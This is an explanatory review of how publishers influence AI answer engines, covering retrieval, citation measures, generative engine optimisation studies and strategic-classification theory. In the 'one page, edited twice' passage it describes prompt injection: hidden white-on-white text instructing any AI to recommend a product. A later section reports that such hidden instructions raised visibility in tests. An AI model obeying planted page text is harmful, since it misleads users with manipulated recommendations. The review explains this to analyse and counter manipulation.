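# Feedback between AI answer engines and the web pages written to influence them

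## What is an answer engine, and why would anyone write for it?

An answer engine retrieves web pages in response to a question and uses a language model to write a single answer, usually citing some of those pages. ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews all work this way. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang et al., 2025) contrasts such systems with older search engines, which return a ranked list of documents for the user to read.

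A publisher here is anyone who puts pages on the web and gains from being cited or described well, such as a company, a news site, a forum user or a private individual. Some publishers now write pages to influence answer engines. The engines then retrieve those pages and base their later answers partly on them.

Search engine optimisation (SEO) is a precursor to this practice. Conventional search engines crawl the web, index it and rank pages against a query, and site owners have adjusted their pages to rank higher for about as long as these engines have existed. SEO targets the signals used to rank pages, which *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists as keyword relevance, link structure, content quality and user engagement. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) named the newer practice generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means changing or creating web content so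 that answer engines cite it or repeat it more. The term covers both honest rewriting and trickery.

### One question through the pipeline

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT which wireless earbuds to buy for a noisy commute. Before searching, the engine usually rewrites the question into its own search queries, perhaps "best noise cancelling earbuds commuting 2026". OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks about the latest drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", then send narrower queries once the first results come back.

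Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, observed this in the live product. Between March and July 2026 they asked ChatGPT 80 questions, 20 times each in the two settings they studied most fully, and read the data stream behind every answer. The GPT-5.5 Instant setting issued about 1.5 queries per answer and never searched for the user's exact wording. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which they could test on only 30 questions, issued nearly 12 queries over about three rounds. Google calls the same step query fan-out, and its numbers may be far larger. The trade news site PPC Land reports that Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, put the count in the company's AI Mode at tens, hundreds or even thousands of sub-queries.

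The system then retrieves pages by scoring those in its index against each query, either by the words they share or by embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It keeps the best-scoring pages, which for GPT-5.5 Instant meant about 23 main pages per answer. The language model receives extracts from these pages along with the question and writes its answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Which extract the model gets seems to matter. Jiang and colleagues found that about 17% of the extracts from cited pages ran to 500 characters or more, compared with 2% of those from uncited pages, though they describe this as an association, not a cause.

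Finally, the engine attaches citations. GPT-5.5 Instant cited about 6.5 pages per answer, counting supporting pages grouped under a cited one. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) replayed 651 questions about American home internet through OpenAI's programming interface, using a small model, and found that it cited a smaller share of the pages it consulted, 3 out of 26. The engine cited 44% of the pages that its search ranked first and under 4% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth.

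An engine's selection rule is everything in it that decides which pages it retrieves, uses and cites. Nobody has written this rule down as a list of criteria, and parts of it are accidental. When Chen and Koudas gave ChatGPT's model the same eight sources in different orders, the model cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last.

It is not clear how closely the rule follows ordinary search ranking. Google states in its guide for site owners that its AI features rely on its core ranking systems and that SEO therefore still applies. But Chen and Koudas found that 93% of the pages Gemini cited did not appear in Google's top 50 results for the queries Gemini had issued, and the gap was even wider for ChatGPT. They tested Gemini through its API, which is a different product from the AI answers on Google's results page, so Google's statement and their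 finding may both be true.

### What the model remembers and what it looks up

A language model also retains information from the large body of text it was trained on. Its answer about earbuds can therefore draw on both the pages it has just retrieved and what it learned about Sony or Bose in training months earlier.

All 22,315 pages that ChatGPT cited in the replay by Chen and Koudas were pages that its own search had just returned, so citation depends on retrieval. A brand can be named without retrieval, however. Of the times ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question had not named, 46% had no cited page that named the brand. The model's memory also affects what it searches for. If the model, asked without web access, already recommended a brand for a question, it included that brand in its search queries 67% of the time, against 11% otherwise. A small earbud maker that is absent from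 the model's memory has to reach the answer through retrieval.

Retrieval is also the quicker way to influence an answer. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain put an invented article on his personal website that ranked him first among technology reporters at competitive hot dog eating. He recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating it within 24 hours. The test was easy because no other page competed on the subject, but it does show how quickly a new page can affect answers.

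Trained knowledge changes only when a company trains a new model or updates an old one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists June 2026 as the end of that model's training data and 1 September 2026 as its release date. A review that went online in July could reach the model through a search on the day of release, but only a later model could learn it in training. Site owners can treat the two routes separately. For example, they can allow OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, and block its training crawler, GPTBot.

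### What a publisher stands to gain

The most obvious gain is a sale. Wen and colleagues cite a Salesforce survey of 8,350 shoppers in 21 countries, in which 39% used AI for finding products and related tasks. A review site's owner wants visits because they bring advertising income or commissions on purchases. A consultant may want a reputation, and a campaign group may want readers to believe something, even if they never learn where the belief came from.

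In a list of ten links, a page in third place still has its own line, but it persuades only the users who choose to open it. An answer engine can put the page's content straight into the text that the user reads. If few other sources cover the subject, one page can supply nearly all of the answer, as Germain's did. *Beyond Keywords* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures a source's influence by how many of its key facts reach the answer and how far it dominates the whole, as well as by its citation.

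Conversely, a page may shape the answer but receive no visitor, because the user already has what they came for. Aggarwal and colleagues raised this worry in 2023. Google (2025) was more optimistic, saying that AI Overviews display a wider range of sources and make it easy to click through to them. Publishers' traffic data, discussed later, bear on this disagreement and on who keeps writing. Citations and visits are now separate, and a publisher who only wants to be believed can do without the visits.

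Position in a list was simple to measure. The equivalent for an answer is visibility: how much, how early and how prominently the engine cites or uses a page. Aggarwal and colleagues proposed a basic measure for a cited page $c$:

$$\text{visibility}(c)=\frac{\text{words in the sentences that cite } c}{\text{words in the whole answer}}$$

When a sentence cites several pages, they split its words equally. Suppose a 100-word answer about earbuds has 30 words that cite only the review site and 20 that cite both the review site and a shop. The review site scores (30 + 10)/100, or 0.4. A second version of the score gives later sentences less weight, on the assumption that fewer people read that far. Neither version counts a page that informed the answer but wasn't cited. *EcoGEO* (2026) lists such indirect use as one possible outcome for a source, along with being retrieved but not cited and being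 cited with hardly any effect on the text.

### One page, edited twice

A hobbyist might wear six pairs of earbuds on a commuter train for a month, time the batteries, and publish the results under the title "My month in sound". The useful finding, that the cheapest pair ran for 5 hours 40 minutes with noise cancelling on, is in the ninth paragraph. This page is an honest source because its author reports what they found and does not shape the page to mislead the engine or the reader.

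The hobbyist now wants answer engines to cite the page. They retitle it "Which earbuds last longest with noise cancelling on?", move the result to the top, and add the test date and a sentence on how they timed the earbuds. The page is still an honest source, and now an engine can match it to the question more easily and a human reader finds the answer sooner. This is improvement, meaning a change that raises visibility by making the page more useful or accurate.

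A less scrupulous owner starts with the same page and adds a battery figure from a laboratory that does not exist and praise from an invented audio engineer. They publish forty near-copies, one for each way of phrasing the question. They also add a line, in white text on a white background, telling any AI system to recommend the cheapest pair. This trick is called prompt injection because the model may treat the planted text as an instruction. These are all forms of manipulation, which means changing a page to raise its visibility without making it more useful or accurate for the reader.

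Wen and colleagues observe that the two owners have the same objective, but the dishonest one has dropped the constraint of truthfulness. They draw the line between benign and malicious optimisation roughly at fabrication and planted instructions. The definition of manipulation used here is broader. For example, the hobbyist might only replace careful wording with a confident, expert tone, which is one of the rewriting methods that Aggarwal and colleagues tested. This involves no lying and changes none of the facts. If the engine cites the page more as a result, the reader has gained nothing and some other page has lost visibility.

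Engines have trouble telling these edits apart. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) describes how publishers can adapt directly to the engine's rules, while the engine has to infer from the rewritten text whether the quality behind it is real. A new title and a battery-life figure in the first paragraph look much the same whether or not anyone tested the battery.

### The loop and its two speeds

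These pieces form a loop. The engine answers questions and cites some pages. Publishers see which pages it cites and change their own. The engine then reads the changed web and answers again.

The second step is harder than it sounds, because an engine may retrieve different pages each time it is asked the same question. In the traces that Jiang and colleagues collected, about 45% of the pages that GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved for a question turned up in only one of 20 runs. A publisher who checks only once after an edit may therefore mistake chance for the effect of the edit. Companies such as Profound, AirOps and Goodie sell services that repeatedly send many queries to live engines and track which brands and pages appear. Google offers site owners a similar report for its own products, showing how often its AI answers to a group of queries included a link to their site.

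The feedback loop can run at two speeds. In the faster one, publishers keep adapting to a fixed selection rule. *CHASE* (2026) simulates this case, with creators repeatedly adjusting their pages to whatever features were associated with a high rank. The simulation deliberately leaves out most of the real pipeline.

In the slower loop, the engine changes too. Its designers may notice a trick and penalise it. Google's guide, which PPC Land dates to 15 May 2026, warns that making separate pages for every variation of a query breaks its spam policy when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers. Sometimes the engine changes for reasons unrelated to publishers. OpenAI retired two of the four ChatGPT settings that Jiang and colleagues were studying before they could finish collecting data, and the settings differed in how many queries they issued and how many pages they retrieved.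 A future model may also train on pages that publishers wrote for its predecessor, and those pages would then affect what the model learns in training as well as what it finds when it searches.

A result about one speed may not hold for the other. If the rule is fixed, one can ask where the pages end up, but if the rule responds to them, they may never settle.

Three questions follow. The first is whether the loop operates outside the laboratory, which it does only if edits change what live engines answer and many publishers make such edits. The second is whether the loop settles. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) treats stability as a pure Nash equilibrium, a set of pages, one per publisher, from which no publisher gains by changing only their own. A stable web could still be bad, full of confident pages that nobody checked. The third is whether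 an engine can have a selection rule that rewards improvement but not manipulation, and that still finds the page by the hobbyist who timed the batteries and never thought about answer engines.

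## How do strategic classification and performative prediction describe the loop?

Two theories from machine learning, both older than answer engines, describe loops of this kind. Strategic classification studies what happens when people see the rule that will be used to judge them and can spend effort or money to change their features in response. It fits the faster loop, in which publishers adapt to a fixed rule. Performative prediction studies models whose deployment changes the data they later receive, which fits the slower loop, where the engine changes too. Most results in both fields are proofs about simplified settings.

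### Raising the bar

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that pupils whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. If a school chose its pupils by the number of books their parents own, parents who heard about this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads, and the number would then predict very little.

"Strategic Classification" models this as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule $f$ that gives every input either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant starts with true features $x$ and can change them to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$, which both players know. Contestant picks the $y$ that maximizes $f(y)-c(x,y)$. Going from −1 to +1 is a gain of 2, so Contestant changes only when some accepted $y$ has $c(x,y)<2$. Jury wants to classify the original $x$ correctly and works out Contestant's response before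 publishing the rule. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits and the other responds.

Suppose an engine scores pages on a single scale, and the pages that deserve citation are those above 5. Faking each extra point takes a publisher one unit of effort, and a citation is worth two units. If the engine sets its bar at 5, publishers will raise every page that starts above 3 to the bar. If it sets the bar at 7, only pages that started above 5 are worth raising to the bar, so the engine cites the pages it should. Hardt and colleagues proved that no rule does better than a threshold like this when costs are "separable", meaning that each state has a fixed value and the cost of a move is the new state's value minus the old one's, or zero if the new value is lower. They also gave an efficient way to find the threshold from labelled examples. For more general costs, they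 proved that no efficient method can get very close to the best rule unless P = NP.

The higher bar works only if everyone responds by raising their page's score. A hobbyist whose page starts at 6, and who never thinks about answer engines, stays at 6 and loses the citation. This can't happen in the model, because Contestant always makes the best move. People with good pages who do raise their scores spend effort on it without helping any reader.

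Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on real review spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with simulated gaming. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when the gaming was slight. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a lasting alternative, since outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. Companies that send thousands of test queries to answer engines are trying to infer the engines' rules in roughly this way.

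### Making useful effort pay

That model treats all changes as gaming. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) allow some of the effort to be worthwhile. In their example, a restaurant on a review platform can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but it can also raise its review and visit numbers by improving the restaurant.

In their model, a person divides limited effort among several actions, and the evaluator sees only the features that result. Their main example is a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Say an hour of studying adds 2 points to the test and 2 to the homework, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test alone and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. If only the test counts, the student scores highest by cheating. If both count equally, the student scores highest by studying,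 because an hour of it adds 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3.

Whether the teacher can reward studying depends on how long the student would have to cheat and copy to get the same marks. Matching one hour of studying takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. Studying is faster, so some set of weights will reward it. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, 48 minutes would be enough, and no rule that never penalizes higher marks could get the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if any rule of this type produces the desired effort, a simple weighted sum of the features does too.

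A publisher faces the same choice between timing batteries and inventing figures or buying mentions on other sites. Language models make it much quicker to invent figures, but a month of test commutes still takes a month, so testing is probably becoming a worse use of effort compared with invention. An engine could avoid this if it found a feature that only real testing raises. It could also penalise fabrications it catches, but the model doesn't cover this because it assumes that effort can only raise a feature.

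### When the rule learns from pages it has changed

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, let the designer keep learning. They write $\theta$ for the settings of a model and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. They call $D$ the distribution map. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on one data point $z$. Retraining means finding the settings with the lowest average loss on the data that the last model produced:

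$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Here $t$ counts the rounds and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over data drawn from $D(\theta_t)$.

Suppose an engine learns one number, the typical count of statistics on a good page. Without any engine, publishers would use 4 on average. When the engine's estimate is $\theta$, they use an average of $4+\varepsilon\theta$, where $\varepsilon$ is how strongly they react to the estimate. With squared error as the loss, the best new estimate is the current average. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the engine starts from $\theta=0$, retraining gives 4, 6, 7 and 7.5, approaching 8, and the remaining gap halves each round. If $\varepsilon$ is 1.2, the estimates are 4, 8.8, 14.6 and 21.5, and they keep growing. In practice the growth would stop, if only because a page can hold only so many statistics.

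A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, as 8 is here. Retraining leaves such a model unchanged. The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining must reach a single stable point, from any start:

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when $\theta$ changes by one unit. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data must shift to turn one distribution into the other. The slope of the loss with respect to $\theta$ changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in $\theta$ or the data. The loss curves upwards by at least $\gamma$ everywhere, so it has a single minimum. For squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, which is why 1 is the dividing line in the statistics example.

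The proof compares two possible starting models. Each retraining multiplies the distance between them by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this factor is below 1, the distance shrinks toward zero, and retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that if any one of the conditions fails, retraining can go on forever without converging.

Strategic classification is a special case of this framework. $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of pages after each owner has changed their original page in the way that benefits them most under the rule $\theta$. Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with 18,357 real credit records, letting loan applicants adjust three of ten features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to change, but failed to settle when they were easy to change.

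### A stable engine need not be the best one

The average loss of a model on the data that it produces is its performative risk:

$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest performative risk. In the statistics example, the stable estimate of 8 is also optimal because it matches the average page exactly. But the stable and optimal models can differ when a prediction changes how predictable the outcome is.

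Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$. The coin has the bias $\mu$ anyway, and the prediction adds $\varepsilon\theta$. The model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the loss is again squared error. Then

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}}=\frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

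With $\mu=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the stable value of $\theta$ is 0.133 and the optimal value is 0.2. When $X$ is +1, the stable model predicts heads 63.3% of the time, which matches the true frequency. The optimal model predicts 70%, but the true frequency is 65%. Its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Its average squared error is 0.230, compared with 0.232 for the stable model. If its designers kept retraining it, $\theta$ would fall to 0.15 and then move toward 0.133.

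An engine at its optimum might similarly overrate one type of page because doing so makes the web more uniform and easier to judge. Low performative risk means only that the engine predicts well, and readers may or may not be better off, depending on what the loss measures.

Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. As the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains, testing a model for stability requires only the data that the model itself produces. Testing whether it is optimal requires knowing how the world would respond to every other model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal points lie close together when $\varepsilon$ is small relative to $\gamma$ and the loss does not change too sharply with the data. They are not always close, however, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples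 in which the only stable point has the highest performative risk of all.

### What the symbols stand for

Applied to an answer engine, the symbols might be read as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning for an answer engine |
|---|---|
| $\theta$ | The part of the selection rule that the engine learns from data |
| $z$ | One page, together with whatever the engine later finds out about its value to readers |
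| $D(\theta)$ | The mix of pages online once publishers have reacted to the rule |
| $\ell(z;\theta)$ | How badly the engine misjudges a page |
| $PR(\theta)$ | The average misjudgement on the web that the rule has helped to create |
| $\varepsilon$ | How far pages move when the rule moves by one unit |
| $\beta$, $\gamma$ | How sharply the slope of the training loss can change, and how strongly the loss curves |

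An engine's designers choose the loss, so they have some control over $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Publishers determine $\varepsilon$, which depends on how much they gain from a citation and how easily they can change a page.

### How far can an engine move people?

A related quantity measures the total reaction that a company could cause. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as

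$$P=\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\,d(z_i,\,z_i^{a})$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in a group and $a$ is any action open to the company. Person $i$'s data are $z_i$ now and would be $z_i^{a}$ if the company took action $a$, and $d$ measures the distance between the two. Performative power is the largest average change in the group's data that any one action could cause. A company with little performative power can do no better than fit the data it already sees, but one with a lot can also gain by steering people towards behaviour that suits it. Hardt and colleagues give separate versions for creators whose content a platform ranks and for viewers who watch that content.

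Good evidence on the audience's side comes from a live system. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results for more than 80 volunteers during their normal searches. Over five months it recorded about 57,000 queries. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the move coincided with adverts or shopping boxes, its clicks fell by 66%. The effect on Bing appeared even larger, though the volunteers used Bing too little for a precise estimate.

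These figures are lower bounds on Google's power over its users, because the company could do more than swap a few results. They are weaker evidence of its power over publishers. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner that shares its short title with the 2020 paper, states the bound for groups whose members do not affect one another. That assumption is reasonable for searchers, who click separately, but not for publishers, who compete for the same places. The experiment also covered ranked links, so the figures for AI answers could be quite different. The experiment does show that the stakes for publishers are high, and a large $\varepsilon$ would not be surprising.

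Competition between companies might reduce this power. In a simple model, Hardt and colleagues found that two firms offering perfect substitutes can end up with no performative power, because people leave any firm that demands burdensome changes. This probably doesn't apply to publishers, because the same page can serve ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity at once, so a publisher doesn't have to leave one engine to join another. If the engines reward similar features, their influence may even add up.

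### Where the fit is poor

The convergence theorem requires that a small change in the rule cause only a small change in the pages. Citation is often all-or-nothing, so a small change in the rule can instead change the pages abruptly. Suppose $\theta$ is the engine's estimate of how likely a page with laboratory figures is to be reliable, and the engine cites such pages only if $\theta$ is at least one half. When it cites them, many fakers add such figures and the pages become unreliable. When it stops, the fakers leave and the remaining pages are reliable. Repeated retraining therefore makes $\theta$ alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely. Perdomo and colleagues use an example with the same numbers to show that a stable point may not exist, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common wherever someone acts on a prediction by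 applying a cut-off.

This problem may be milder on the real web. Publishers have different costs, so they would probably not all switch at once, and their total reaction could be fairly gradual even if each publisher's is abrupt. Engines also retrieve different pages each time someone asks the same question, so a small edit may only change a page's chance of being cited.

Competition among publishers is harder to model this way. The Contestant's best reply depends only on the Jury's rule, whereas a publisher's also depends on the content of rival pages, because an answer has room for only a few citations. $D(\theta)$ then stands for the outcome of a second game among publishers. If that game has several equilibria, one rule could lead to several versions of the web, and if it has none, $D(\theta)$ may not settle. Whether such equilibria exist is discussed later.

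A web page is also not a list of numbers with a known cost for each change. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticises the original model's separable costs as unrealistic because, for any two states $x$ and $z$, they make moving in at least one direction costless. But rewriting a chatty review in a formal tone takes work, and so does the reverse. Other models assume less knowledge. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the designer knows neither the true features nor the costs of the people being judged and has to learn from how they respond. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to people who may not fully understand the rule, which is true of publishers.

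Performative prediction needs no cost function, only a distance between pages, but it is unclear which distance to use. Changing a battery life from 5 hours 40 minutes to 8 hours 40 minutes alters one character and may hardly move the page in an embedding space, yet it destroys the page's value. Also, when the engine sees only a sample of pages, the sample size that Perdomo and colleagues need for their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of features, and embeddings often have hundreds.

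Perhaps the largest gap is that engines often change for reasons other than retraining on what publishers did. Designers write a new spam penalty by hand or replace the language model because a better one is ready. The theorem describes a sequence in which each model is the best fit to the data that the previous one produced. A handwritten penalty doesn't belong to that sequence, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether a loop that includes one will settle. For now, the theory is more useful for identifying factors that matter, such as how hard faking is and how strongly publishers react, than for predicting where a particular engine will end up.

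### What has changed since 2020

Researchers have since relaxed several of the original assumptions. One, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, is that people react to each model as if it were the first. This doesn't hold on the web, where pages written for last year's rule are still online. In newer "stateful" versions, the next distribution depends on the previous one as well as on the current model. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, use such a version to study how much a model can learn from a sample that also reacts to its predictions. In the worst case, the sample changes to fit the predictions while the wider population moves away from them. They prove limits on the resulting error and illustrate them with German unemployment records. The limits become looser as the model changes the population more, so there is a trade-off between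 influencing people and learning about them. An engine that tested a new rule on a few topics could get misleading results if publishers elsewhere reacted differently.

Other work changes how the designer retrains. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, distinguishes self-fulfilling loops, where a prediction encourages the predicted outcome, from self-negating ones, where the prediction discourages it. Gaming can easily be self-negating. Suppose the engine rates the reliability of pages with laboratory figures at $\theta$ out of 10, and their true reliability is $10-1.2\theta$ because a high rating attracts fakes. Starting from 5, retraining gives 4, 5.2, 3.8 and 5.5, and the swings keep growing. If the engine trains on the last two rounds together, it gets 4, 4.6, 4.8, 4.3 and 4.5, and settles near 4.55. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in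 *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that using data from earlier rounds leads to a stable point in a broader class of problems, and can do so faster. Using earlier data would not stabilize the statistics example at $\varepsilon=1.2$, where the estimates diverge in a single direction.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) covers strong reactions of that kind. Hardt assumes that part of each outcome, such as a page's intrinsic quality, doesn't depend on the model, and that the rest is proportional to the model's prediction. He then adds a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions, which divides each new estimate by $1+\delta$. With $\delta=0.5$, the estimate in the statistics example at $\varepsilon=1.2$ no longer diverges and settles at 13.3. This is too low, because pages would then average 20 statistics. But Hardt proved that, in general,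 the ranking is still correct. For example, if clicks depend 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on its quality, repeated training still ends up ranking items by quality.

This is encouraging for answer engines, but the clean result requires the model's influence to work the same way on every page. Hardt also gives a formula for when it doesn't. Under a penalty $\delta$, a page with fixed quality $s$ and feedback $b$ ends up with a score of $s/(1+\delta-b)$. Suppose a carefully tested page has a quality of 4 and an author who never reacts to the engine, so $b=0$, while a polished page has a quality of 3 and $b=0.5$. Without a penalty, the tested page scores 4 and the polished page scores 6, so the worse page ranks higher. With $\delta=2$, they score 1.33 and 1.2, so the tested page ranks higher. A strong enough penalty can therefore protect an author who doesn't react to the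 engine, provided that the engine can measure quality and that gaming has not already changed what its measurements mean.

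## Can a publisher change what an AI answer says?

The simplest way to test a publisher's influence is to change one page, leave everything else alone and ask the same question again. Aggarwal and colleagues did this in their 2023 paper. Their laboratory engine gave the text of Google's top five results for a question to GPT-3.5, which wrote an answer with citations. For each of 1,000 test questions, they chose one of the five pages at random and had a language model produce nine versions of it, each with a different kind of edit. Some edits added material, such as statistics, quotations, citations of other sources or extra keywords from the question. Others changed only the writing, for example to make it simpler, more fluent or more authoritative.

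Aggarwal and colleagues mainly used the word-based visibility measure that gives less weight to later sentences, so the last sentence of a ten-sentence answer counts for about 40% as much as the first. They scaled the scores so that the five pages shared 100 points, and an unedited page got 19.3 on average. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2, the source of the paper's often-repeated gain of "up to 40%". Adding statistics instead raised it to 25.2, while keyword stuffing, an old SEO trick, lowered it to 17.7. They also tried a few of the edits on Perplexity, a live product, where adding quotations raised a page's score from 24.1 to 29.1.

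The model that made the edits worked from a prompt and the page, so it had no new evidence to add. In one of the paper's examples, it inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" into an article about robots and jobs without a source, and the article's visibility rose by 65.5%. The visibility score doesn't measure whether a figure is real, so it can't be used to tell manipulation with an invented figure from the addition of a real one, which might have improved the article.

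Aggarwal and colleagues also edited all five pages at once. When they added citations to every page, the score of the page Google had ranked fifth rose 115%, and the score of the page ranked first fell 30%. The pages share a fixed number of points, so each gain comes out of another page's score, and a page that starts with few points can double them easily. The result may still be good news for small websites, which is how Aggarwal and colleagues interpreted it.

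### Learning what an engine prefers

Aggarwal and colleagues chose their nine edits by hand. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, automated this step with a system called AutoGEO. For each training question, AutoGEO picks the two source pages whose visibility in the engine's answer differs most. It then asks a language model to explain why the engine used one so much more than the other. Further prompts condense these explanations, merge thousands of them into candidate rules and discard the ambiguous ones. The published examples include covering all the key aspects of the topic, explaining how and why, and giving step-by-step instructions on shopping questions.

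A language model then rewrites a page to follow the rules. Wu and colleagues also trained a much smaller model to do this for less than 1% of the cost. They rewarded it for raising visibility, following the rules and keeping the original page's main points.

In the tests, each question came with five fixed pages from an archive of web text, and AutoGEO rewrote one of them. With Gemini as the engine, the rewritten page's score on research questions rose from 20.2 to 43.8 points out of 100. Improving fluency, the best of the 2023 edits, raised it to 27.8. On shopping questions, AutoGEO raised the score from 18.3 to 34.1. The paper's headline gain of 36% is smaller than these gains because it averages the large and small versions of AutoGEO and compares them with the best earlier edit rather than with an untouched page. With Claude as the engine, the score on research questions rose only to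 30.5.

The rules that AutoGEO learned from Gemini, GPT and Claude overlapped by about 80% on the same questions. Rules for research questions and shopping questions overlapped by only 35%. A publisher could probably write one page for several engines, then, but would need a different style for a different subject.

Wu and colleagues call their method cooperative because most measures of answer quality held steady or rose slightly. I am more cautious about the Claude results, because precision, one of two measures of how faithful the answers were to their sources, fell from 96.5 to 85.0.

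The tests also graded the engine's answers without checking whether the material added to the pages was true. A model told to cover a topic comprehensively may invent some of what it adds. Hidden instructions to the engine's model also raised visibility, but by less than AutoGEO's rewriting did, and they made the answers slightly less clear and insightful.

### More words or an earlier mention

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, got much weaker results from similar edits. They used about 1,900 questions on retail products, video games, books, news, debates and general web topics, and measured how early the answer cited the edited page. With GPT-4o mini as the engine, only three of 54 combinations of edit and subject gave a statistically significant gain. Placing a summary written for language models at the top of the page moved the page up the citation order by 0.36 places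 for retail and 0.24 for video games, and applying many edits together moved it up by 0.18 for retail. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the engine, no edit gave a significant gain on any subject.

Listing the page first among the sources given to GPT-4o mini had a much larger effect, moving the page's citation up by 0.70 places for news and 2.77 for retail. Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional SEO still matters more than rewriting for the model. Their comparison slightly favors SEO, because they put the page first by hand and a real publisher would have to outrank every rival. The effect of order also depends on the model. It was roughly half as large with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and when Chen and Koudas shuffled the sources in their experiment, Gemini cited a source about equally often in every position.

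Puerto and colleagues then increased the number of competitors using the same edit from one of ten to all ten. The average gain per adopter fell steadily and approached zero when all ten used it. This is almost unavoidable when the measure is a ranking, because only one product can come first. They tested only a single round of edits. Repeated optimisation by a whole population is a separate problem, discussed later.

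Similar edits did well in one study and badly in another, which Puerto and colleagues attribute to the studies' different measures. Suppose an answer about earbuds cites the hobbyist's page third and has 20 words about it. After an edit, the answer still cites the page third but has 35 words about it. That is a 75% gain by word count, with no change in position. The position-weighted score that Aggarwal and colleagues used doesn't isolate position, because it also rises with the number of words. A shop may care most about being named first, while a campaign group may prefer to have more of its argument in the text.

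Wu and colleagues reran the 2023 edits on a newer model with the same kind of word-based score, and most of the gains shrank, so the measure is probably not the whole explanation.

| Edit | Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-3.5 (points out of 100) | Wu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 (points out of 100) | Puerto and colleagues, GPT-4o mini (places gained on web questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.4 | 0 |
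| Quotations | 27.2 | 23.1 | 0.00 |
| Statistics | 25.2 | 19.9 | −0.53 |
| Citations of sources | 24.6 | 21.5 | +0.03 |
| Better fluency | 24.7 | 23.7 | +0.03 |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3 | 22.1 | −0.04 |

The benefit of adding statistics almost disappeared. The first two columns use questions from the same collection but different candidate pages, so the newer model may not be the only cause. Still, a publisher who follows advice from 2023 may be optimising for an engine that is no longer in use.

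### Ninety days of live answers

These laboratory engines all received a fixed set of pages. On the live web, a page first has to get into the set that the engine receives. Chen and Koudas collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days ending in September 2026. Most were about American home internet, a market with a few large brands. The rest were about proposal software for architecture, engineering and construction firms, a market with many small vendors.

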